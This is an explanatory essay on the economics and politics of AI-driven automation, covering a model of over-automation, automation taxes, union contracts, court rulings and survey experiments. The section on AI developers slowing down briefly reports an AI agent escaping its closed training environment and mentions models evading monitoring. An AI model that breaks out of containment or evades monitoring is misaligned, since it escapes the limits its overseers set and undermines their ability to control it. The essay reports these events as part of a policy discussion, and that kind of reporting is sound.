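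Automation also gets harder as it goes on, because firms start with the tasks that suit AI best. Once a firm has automated a share *x* of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs an extra *k* × *x*, where *k* measures the friction. The firm stops when the saving on the next task only just covers the friction and its own lost sales, so that *s* = *kx* + *l*/*N*. A single owner of all the firms would count all of the lost sales and stop when *s* = *kx* + *l*. Rearranging gives the share of tasks automated:

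- by each firm acting alone: (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*
- when joint profit is highest: (*s* − *l*)/*k*

Suppose there are five firms and *k* is 1. The wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. A dismissed worker earns back 30% of her wage and spends half of her income on the industry's products, so *l* is 1 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. A firm that automates a task loses a fifth of that in sales, or 0.07, so each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07, or 63% of its tasks. The firms' joint profit would be highest if each automated 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%.

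Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task changes by:

- *sx* − *kx*²/2 − *l* × (average share automated across the industry)

If all five firms stop at automating 35% of their tasks, each gains 0.245 − 0.061 − 0.123, or about 0.061 per task. If they all go on to 63%, each gains 0.441 − 0.198 − 0.221, or 0.022. At a wage of $100,000 a year, the extra automation cuts the owners' gain per original job from about $6,100 to $2,200. The workers' average income, including what dismissed workers earn elsewhere, falls from $75,500 to $55,900.

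A firm that understands all this still has no reason to stop at 35%. The table shows its gain per task, depending on what it does and what the other four do:

| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| This firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Whatever its rivals do, a firm does better by automating 63%, by 0.039 in both columns. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if AI had never existed, and it only reduces the industry's automation from 63% to about 57%. By the counterfactual test, one firm holding back changes little, but all five holding back would cut automation almost in half.

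Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35%, each of two firms 52.5%, and each of a very large number of firms nearly 70%. A common owner who controlled all the firms would therefore automate less. The study of merging investment funds, however, found that companies with a common owner automated more. The two results are compatible because they concern different markets. A common owner has a reason to automate less, to keep its companies from destroying each other's sales, and a reason to automate more, to keep them from bidding up each other's wages.

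Mediocre AI can leave every firm worse off than before AI. If AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, it saves only 0.2 per task, less than the 0.35 in lost sales, so joint profit is highest with no automation. The five firms would still automate 13% of their tasks, and each would lose about 0.028 per task. AI that produces more per task than a person doesn't solve the problem either. Each firm then automates further to take customers from the others, but none gains any customers when they all do this.

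### Which policies would close the gap?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several policies against the model. With the numbers above, they would have these effects:

| Policy | Firms automate | Joint profit is highest at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 58% | 35% |
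| Dismissed workers replace 60% of their wage | 66% | 50% |
| Four of the five firms make a pact | 42% (the fifth: 63%) | 35% |

The tax works because it charges each firm for the harm it does to its rivals. A firm already bears 0.07 of the 0.35 in lost sales, and the tax adds the missing 0.28. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and it is a standard remedy for pollution. At a wage of $100,000, it would come to $28,000 a year for each automated job, almost as much as the AI itself costs. Even a tax half that size would lower automation to 49% and recover three-quarters of the lost profit.

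Firms would oppose the tax unless they got much of the money back. At 35% automation, each firm would pay 0.098 per task, turning its gain of 0.061 into a loss of 0.037. But if the government returned 60% of the revenue to firms in equal lump sums, their owners would do as well as they do without the tax. The other 40% could go to the workers who lost their jobs.

A basic income doesn't affect a firm's decision whether to automate its next task, because it raises spending by the same amount either way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see it as a useful complement to the tax, because it protects people's living standards. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the most profitable choice is the same whether a firm keeps 80% of its profit or all of it.

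Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little, because they spend some of it on the industry's products. But no firm would do this voluntarily to protect its sales. For each dollar it gave away, workers would spend 50 cents on the industry's products, and only 10 cents of that would come back to the firm.

Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap between how much firms automate and the best level of automation. They reduce the harm automation does, which raises the best level from 35% to 50%. Firms also automate slightly more, because each automated task now loses them fewer sales. If dismissed workers found jobs that paid better than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

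A pact helps its members, but a firm that stays out gains more. If four firms agree to maximise their combined profit, each gains 0.044 per task, twice as much as without a pact. The fifth gains 0.081 while contributing nothing. If all five signed, any one of them would still do better by leaving, as long as the other four kept to an agreement among themselves.

Firms also can't easily see how much work their rivals have automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that automation is largely irreversible, so punishing a firm that broke a pact to limit it wouldn't undo the damage. That claim seems too strong for office work, since Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again about a year after it announced its AI assistant. Competition law might be a bigger obstacle, because such a pact among insurers, for example, would probably keep premiums high.

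To apply the tax, officials would have to measure how much each firm has automated, which is hard because the same AI model can both assist and replace people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would allow a rough estimate. They also accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, so governments might need to coordinate or tax imports, as some do for carbon.

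### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the model, workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which few real workers do. If claims handlers spend 2% of their income on insurance, *l* falls to 0.014. Five insurers would then automate 69.7% of their tasks, close to the 68.6% that would maximize their joint profit, so they would gain almost nothing from a pact or a tax.

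Shops and restaurants still lose the dismissed handlers' spending, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that looking at one industry alone understates the harm. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but then the firms that automate and the firms that lose sales are mostly in different industries. An agreement among insurers couldn't solve that problem, and a policy would have to cover the whole economy.

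Exports weaken the link further. A software company that sells mainly to foreign customers can dismiss half its programmers without noticeably reducing its customers' incomes. If companies in every country did the same, it would lose some sales as its customers' spending fell, but no national government could correct for that alone.

The example also assumes that dismissed workers permanently lose 70% of their pay, even after counting income from new jobs and benefits. The usual estimates of lasting losses after a layoff are closer to 15%. With that figure, firms would automate 68.5% of their tasks and the best level would be 62.5%, a gap of 6 points instead of 28. Losses from AI may be larger than those from past layoffs, however, if AI also takes over the related jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. How quickly workers recover also matters a lot, because even one who eventually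 finds a good job may have little to spend for years.

Falling prices create a deeper problem for the claim that both owners and workers lose. In the basic model, AI produces as much as the people it replaces, so the industry's output never falls. When customers have less to spend, firms sell the same quantity at lower prices. Each remaining dollar buys more, so people who kept their jobs are better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure wages and profits in money, so they leave out this gain. They acknowledge the omission for AI that raises output, where the gain would be largest.

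Owners spend money too, and if they spent half of their profits on the industry's products, as workers do with their wages, firms would automate 58% rather than 63%. Payments to AI suppliers also drop out of the basic model, but in a whole economy they become income for electricians, chip designers and shareholders, who will spend some of it. Central banks can also cut interest rates when overall demand is weak. These responses could replace much of the lost spending, but the people who lost their jobs would still have less to spend.

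Say's Law supports the view that total spending can hold up. As Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the law holds that supply creates its own demand, because anyone who produces something can exchange it for what others produce. With automation, though, the machine's owner produces the goods and can exchange them, while a dismissed claims handler may have nothing that anyone wants to buy. So the law could hold for the economy without helping her. It also doesn't guarantee that owners will spend their gains promptly.

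Published responses have done little to test the paper's mechanism. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) largely restates it. David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote a more critical article, though it doesn't address the paper itself. He rejected forecasts that AI will hollow out the white-collar workforce, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026). If he is right, dismissed workers will replace most of their income and the gap will be small. But his firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in reassuring people.

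Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence to look for is mass layoffs alongside shrinking profits, since technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They accept that AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to produce this pattern, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, which is consistent with their view. Competition may still be pushing firms to automate, but there is little sign that they are losing enough customers as a result to lower their profits.

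### When workers can't borrow

Automation can also be too fast when dismissed workers buy nothing from the firms that replaced them. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) start from the premise that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can't borrow much in the meantime.

Suppose a claims handler who earned $80,000 lives on $30,000 a year for three years while she retrains, and then earns $75,000. She could spread the loss over the rest of her career if she could borrow against her later salary, but no bank will lend on those terms, so she sells her car or falls behind on the rent. An extra $1,000 now is worth far more to her than an extra $1,000 in ten years. The difference is much smaller for the insurer, which can borrow easily.

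The insurer decides whether to automate by comparing costs and savings over time at the interest rate it pays. It ignores that automation lowers the handler's income in the years when she most needs the money. When many firms make the same calculation, they will automate too quickly. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that can't fully relieve the borrowing problem should slow automation down, even if it cares only about efficiency.

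In a 2022 working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would raise welfare by 4%. Slowing automation still brought important gains when the government also provided generous social insurance. These results come from a simulated economy and depend heavily on how hard it is to borrow and change occupations. Still, the mechanism is easier to believe than the loss of customers, because many people can't borrow enough to live on for three years, while few spend half their income on what their employer's industry sells.

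The two theories support similar taxes on automation for different reasons. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms automate too much because they share customers, and a tax would raise their profits if the government returned the money. For Beraja and Zorzi, the harm falls on workers, so employers would have little reason to want a pact to limit automation, even if they could enforce one. Zorzi said in 2022 that a government could stop taxing automation after about 40 years, when the displaced workers would have found new jobs or retired and younger ones could have chosen occupations less at risk.

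### Can AI developers agree to slow down?

AI developers say they face a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). One company can evidently hold back for a while, but it expects this to put it at a disadvantage against its rivals.

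OpenAI's leaders had already argued for restraint. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend.)

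On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way for people to keep control while companies continue to build smarter AI. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

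OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text (lower is better) after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores a few days earlier. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

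Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity alone. Perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on pretraining would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

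Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its score looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways to slow development.

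A limit could also change what companies work on. Kaplan argues that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan wants to track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

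An agreement among developers looks more feasible than one among insurers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a company that pauses training can start again if a rival cheats. Outsiders may also be able to check what developers are doing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

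The developers' incentives may also differ from those in the layoff trap. A firm in that model gains by automating more even if every rival holds back, so it would break a promise to stop unless someone enforced it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over it. If they and their rivals mean it, each company would be willing to stop as long as it could be sure the others had, and reliable checks might be enough. If they would secretly prefer to continue while the others stopped, an agreement would need penalties too. We can't tell from public statements which is true, because a company that intended to cheat would say the same things.

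Competing companies and their governments would all have to adopt the limits together, and no treaty requires them to, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out. The race with China makes joint adoption harder.

These proposals concern the development of AI, not its adoption. If every developer stopped at today's capabilities, insurers could still buy today's models and would have the same reasons to replace their claims handlers. Slower progress would give displaced workers more time to find new jobs before AI could do those too, much like the tax that Beraja and Zorzi recommend. But OpenAI's limits would loosen when developers could show that their safeguards worked, even if the workers had not yet found jobs.

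## What have unions, courts and legislatures changed?

Firms will break a pact to limit automation unless someone can enforce it. A union sometimes can, because it can bargain with all the main employers in an industry at once and strike if they refuse its terms. The Hollywood unions negotiate with an alliance of the major studios, and one contract covers dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas. An employer covered by such a contract has less reason to fear that its rivals will undercut it by automating more.

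Few of these contracts ban a technology outright. Most of their terms require employers to pay for using it, or only to tell the union and discuss it.

### Writers and the price of a rewrite

Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting contract still allows studios to generate scripts with AI but makes doing so less profitable. The Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that AI doesn't count as a writer, and that a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite. Suppose a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. A studio could otherwise save $60,000 by having AI write the draft and hiring a writer to fix it. Under the rule, it has to pay her as the first writer, so the AI draft saves it nothing.

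A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to use it the way some technology companies now require their engineers to. The studio also has to tell her if any material it gives her was generated by AI.

In 2025 the Guild's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to write scripts. But a studio could experiment privately without the Guild finding out, and studios may also have avoided AI because the models of the time wrote scripts they didn't want. Nobody has measured whether the rules saved any writing jobs. The number of jobs fell anyway because the industry shrank, according to the summary of the next contract by WGA (2026).

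That contract runs until May 2030 and adds a rule about training AI. Under the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026), a studio must notify the Guild if it sells an outside company the right to train a publicly available AI system on writers' scripts. The Guild can then ask to discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any", but the studio doesn't have to pay the writers. The rule doesn't cover licences to affiliated companies.

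Musicians have a stronger clause on paper. Their union's agreements with record companies have included some version of a rule on new uses of recordings since the 1940s, according to a court filing by the American Federation of Musicians (AFM, 2026). The current rule requires companies to report such uses and pay the musicians. The union has sued Universal and Warner over licences to the AI music generators Suno and Udio. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports the union's allegation that the companies paid the musicians nothing and wouldn't say which recordings they had licensed. If the union is right, a guarantee of payment is worth little unless the union can find out which recordings a company has licensed.

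### Actors, replicas and synthetic performers

Actors also went on strike in 2023, and AI threatens them more directly because it can copy a face and a voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes digital replicas of real people from "synthetic performers", which aren't based on anyone in particular. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that, under the 2023 contract, a character voiced by a live actor isn't synthetic, and one made to resemble an actual performer is a replica.

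Studios generally need an actor's consent to make or use a replica, and must pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) adds that she can earn residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is shown again, for replicas made during her employment. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* reports complaints about the exceptions, which included the use of actors' past work to train synthetic performers and nearly anything done in post-production.

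The rules on synthetic performers were weaker. A studio that used one in place of an actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. If the studio broke the rule, the union could win only money, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023).

Before the 2026 negotiations, observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studios that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. The studios rejected the idea because they considered such use still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Instead, they agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would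 have to consent and be paid. If a studio violates the agreement, the union can seek damages greater than the actor's fee, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Suppose a synthetic performer would save a studio a $50,000 fee. The Tilly tax would have cancelled that saving in every case. Under the actual terms, the studio keeps the saving if it convinces an arbitrator, but may lose more than $50,000 if it doesn't. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, calls this uncertainty "itself a deterrent" and expects each case to take about a month. A month's delay could easily cost a production more than a synthetic performer would save on a small part, but perhaps not on the lead in a long-running series.

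The new contract also sets minimum pay for replicas that a studio didn't create. It bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. Without this rule, studios could keep filming with copies of the strikers. More than 90% of votes were in favour of the contract, although only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The contract took effect in July 2026, so it is too early to judge its results.

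An earlier dispute over a video game shows why an actor's consent may not be enough. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games over an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in Fortnite. The actor James Earl Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice before he died. According to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, the union objected that the company had introduced AI voices without notifying it or bargaining. Jones could consent to the use of his own voice, but he could not consent for the actors who might otherwise have been hired.

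Crabtree-Ireland argued in March that bargaining has been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He has a point about speed, because both Hollywood unions had contract terms on AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and most of the office workers whose tasks AI can do have no such contract.

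### The dockworkers' ban

The dockworkers went further and won outright bans, one of which covers office work. USMX's *Master Contract*, between the port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, runs from October 2024 to September 2030. Its main rules on technology are:

- **Full automation:** employers can't build terminals or use container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction", or operate the cranes that load and unload ships by remote control.
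- **Clerical work:** employers can't use automation or AI for clerical functions, which include planning where containers go on a ship and recording their arrival. Clerks have to check every container passing through the gate by eye, in real time.
- **Other new technology:** employers can introduce it only after they agree with the union on staffing or an arbitrator decides.
- **Penalties:** a terminal that breaks the technology rules has to pay $10,000 a day, and the union can stop work if the employer won't admit the violation.

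The union can't block other technology indefinitely. The two sides have 120 days to reach a local agreement, and a joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearings. An employer can usually get a binding ruling in about seven months plus the time for hearings, though the ruling may set a staffing level the employer doesn't want.

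Ports have continued to automate up to the limit. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, which still leaves less work than without the technology. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to the 116 it already had. In New Jersey, workers in the new jobs maintain the equipment instead of operating it.

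The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023), so employers have accepted such a ban more than once. The same article reports that the union's president showed a video claiming that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025). But a ship with cargo for New York can't unload it in Rotterdam, so East Coast ports can survive a productivity gap that might ruin a software company.

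The same union got employers to pay for using an earlier technology, the shipping container. Containers allowed people elsewhere to pack goods that dockworkers used to load piece by piece. In 1960 an arbitration board made employers pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton for containers that other workers had loaded or unloaded away from the pier. Employers still make such payments. For a 20-ton container that dockworkers don't pack or unpack, they typically pay $40 toward dockworkers' wage supplements and $20 toward their health care. Containers still came to dominate world shipping, but the dockworkers who remained received part of the gain.

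### What German works councils can block

German workers can influence technology without striking. Staff at any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult. The council's strongest right concerns technology that can monitor staff. If a German insurer wanted software that recorded how quickly each claims handler worked, it would need the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation committee with a neutral chair. Since 2021, it has also been easier for councils to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

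A works council has less power over replacement than over monitoring. If the insurer decided to dismiss 60 of its 100 handlers, it would have to negotiate with the council, which could force the insurer to provide severance pay but couldn't forbid the cuts. The dockworkers' contract, by contrast, protects jobs more firmly than it limits monitoring.

Even a German works council's right to a say in monitoring depends on how a company introduces AI. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to block a company's rules on using ChatGPT. Employees used it in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had provided accounts and could read the logs.

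French staff committees have delayed AI by using their right to be consulted. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started a pilot before its committee had given its opinion. The committee had no veto, so the company could go ahead after the consultation.

The evidence is mixed on whether works councils slow the adoption of technology. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with councils had less digital technology on average, but that the pattern weakened or reversed where many jobs were physically demanding, perhaps because councils welcome machines that spare people heavy work. Belloc, Burdin and Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives used more robots and other advanced technology. Neither study covers generative AI, and both results are mainly correlations. Large,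 well-run firms may be more likely to have both employee representatives and modern equipment.

### Do board seats discourage investment?

Workers in larger German companies also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. They elect a third of the board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, where a chair from the shareholders' side can break a tie. A standard argument in economics is that this will reduce investment, because owners have less reason to buy a new machine if workers can use their power to claim part of the return.

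*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines how giving workers seats on company boards affects firms. Most German stock corporations, however small, once had to give workers a third of their board seats. A reform in August 1994 removed this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but not for existing ones. The researchers compared companies incorporated shortly before and after the reform, which should have been otherwise similar.

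The companies with worker directors accumulated more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. They also employed somewhat more skilled workers. The researchers found no clear effect on profits, and workers' pay didn't rise relative to what similar people earned elsewhere.

This is the best causal evidence on the subject, and it counts strongly against the idea that giving workers a voice stops firms from modernising. One explanation is that worker directors favour investment that keeps production in the company. But capital includes buildings and vehicles as well as machines that replace people, and worker directors with a third of the seats can't outvote the rest of the board. The study therefore doesn't show whether worker directors would lead an insurer to buy software that assists its handlers instead of replacing them, and nobody has yet measured this.

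### Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

Lawmakers have also tried to find out how many jobs AI is replacing. New York requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a "technological innovation or automation" checkbox to the form. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since then, and that none had ticked the box. Yet American employers publicly blamed AI for almost 55,000 job cuts in 2025.

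Employers may be more careful on an official form than on a call with investors. If so, the empty boxes suggest that some of the public claims were AI washing. But employers also have reasons to hide real replacement, and unless someone checks the answers, there is no way to tell from the form which explanation is right. The form also leaves out vacancies that employers don't fill.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The numbers would still depend on each employer's view of what it would have done without AI. States that want stricter rules also face a dispute over whether federal law should override their AI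 laws.

### Can an employer dismiss someone because AI does the job?

In most of the United States, an employer doesn't need a good reason to dismiss someone. French law requires one, but it accepts technological change as an economic reason if the employer first tries to retrain the worker or find her another post.

Chinese law is less clear, and the rulings there depend on whether using AI is a choice. An employer can end a contract if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that the contract can't continue and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a map-data worker whose employer had automated his job with AI. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt the technology. They distinguished that choice from events outside the company's control, such as a natural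 disaster or a change in policy.

A court in Hangzhou took a similar view in a case reported in spring 2026. After AI took over a quality-assurance supervisor's work, his employer, a technology company, offered him another position at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal unlawful and didn't consider the new position a reasonable offer.

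Many headlines overstated these rulings by describing them as a ban on replacing workers with AI. Compensation for unlawful dismissal in China is usually twice the ordinary severance, which is one month's pay per year of service. An employee with ten years' service and a salary of 20,000 yuan a month would normally get 400,000 yuan instead of 200,000, unless a cap for high earners applied. The extra 200,000 yuan is ten months of her salary, so an employer whose software saved nearly all of that salary would recover the money within a year. She could ask for her job back instead, but getting it is difficult if the job no longer exists. Chinese courts also aren't bound by such rulings in the way American or British courts are bound by precedent, although published model cases do guide them.

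The arbitrators' reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves firms no choice. But if every rival had automated and the company would have gone bankrupt without doing the same, its lawyers could argue that circumstances really had changed. Neither ruling shows how a court would treat such a company, and no study has measured whether the rulings have led Chinese employers to dismiss fewer people.

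### Who pays for the protection?

Rules that raise the cost of labour may send work to places where they don't apply. Under the dockworkers' contract, for example, the union and employers have since 2015 charged carriers 55 cents a ton instead of $5.10 on Caribbean trade through certain southern ports, because the full charge made it harder for carriers using union labour to compete on some routes. In Hollywood, the actors' contract has few fixed terms for "vertical" dramas, short serials made for phones. If the big studios start making many of them, the union can ask for talks and publish recommendations, but it can't impose rates.

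Insurers could avoid a union contract more easily than ports, because they could pay a foreign firm to process their files with any software it chose.

Higher pay also gives employers more to gain from automating later. The top basic wage on the docks will rise 62%, from $39 to $63 an hour, by October 2029. A machine that would barely have paid for itself in 2024 may be very profitable when the contract expires in 2030. Employers will then have a stronger reason to resist renewing the ban, and the union will need to be strong enough to insist on it.

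Protecting people who already have jobs may disadvantage newcomers. A dockworker who starts in October 2029 will earn $30 an hour, less than half the top rate, but can reach that rate after four qualifying years. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found a similar division when they studied industrial robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Manufacturing workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in new tasks, and factory jobs were lost entirely because firms hired fewer young people. New service jobs made up for the losses overall, but many of the young people who took them might have preferred factory work.

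Strong worker protection can't be the only cause of this pattern. In the American payroll data on jobs exposed to AI, the gap for young workers also came from reduced hiring, although most American office workers have no union and little protection against dismissal. Even where workers have little protection, employers find it easier to leave a vacancy open than to dismiss an experienced worker.

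Limits on dismissal do little for a graduate who can't find her first job as a claims handler. Staffing rules can help new workers more. When a port has to add a job for each semi-automated crane, for example, someone new can fill it.

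## Does talk of inevitability change policy?

Critics fear that calling AI adoption inevitable could help make it so by discouraging people from seeking limits. Unions and legislators win limits on AI only if someone first thinks they are worth asking for. An insurance claims handler who is convinced that software will take her job whatever anyone does has little reason to strike or sign a petition, and a senator who is convinced of this has little reason to draft a bill.

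The fear is plausible, but it concerns both citizens and policymakers, and the effect on each needs separate evidence. Researchers can test the effect on citizens by randomly assigning people different messages and comparing their answers. They can't randomly assign beliefs to senators, so the evidence on policymakers comes from speeches, plans and votes, which are much harder to interpret.

### Do predictions of job losses put people off politics?

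Many people evidently expect AI to reduce employment but still want politicians to intervene. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among those who read no message before answering, 66% thought AI would cut the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

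*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports signs of discouragement in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after accounting for political views, attitudes to technology and social background. The answers date from 2021, before ChatGPT, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The average answer was 3.16, which is barely above the midpoint on a scale from 1 to 5, though ScienceBlog describes it as well above.

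People who distrust politicians may also expect the worst of AI, so this correlation doesn't show that one belief causes the other. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others read about the reverse. Those who read the job-loss version reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development. ScienceBlog calls the effect very large. But the experiments compared bad news with good news, so the good news may have caused part of the gap by encouraging people.

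Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment that included a group with no news at all. The other participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether the participant would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. Compared with people who read nothing, the answers changed by these percentage points:

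| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

Predicting job losses raised demand for intervention from about 64% to 71%. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces people's potential to mobilise, but only the optimistic and balanced statements did that. The optimistic statement resembles what many AI executives say in public, and it reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic. Executives who want less regulation may gain a little by reassuring people who are worried.

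All of these effects were small, and when the researchers went back to 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Saying yes to a petition in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to signing it. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% went on to do so, and the researchers couldn't trace those signatures back to the statements.

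The two experiments are hard to reconcile. In one, people who read about job losses became less willing to engage than people who read about job gains. In the other, optimism reduced willingness to sign a petition and pessimism had no significant effect. The results may differ because the pessimistic politician also offered a remedy. Predictions of job losses may discourage people mainly when they see nothing that anyone could do about them, and lead people to demand a remedy when one is offered. Neither research team tested this explanation.

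### Earlier dates and better news

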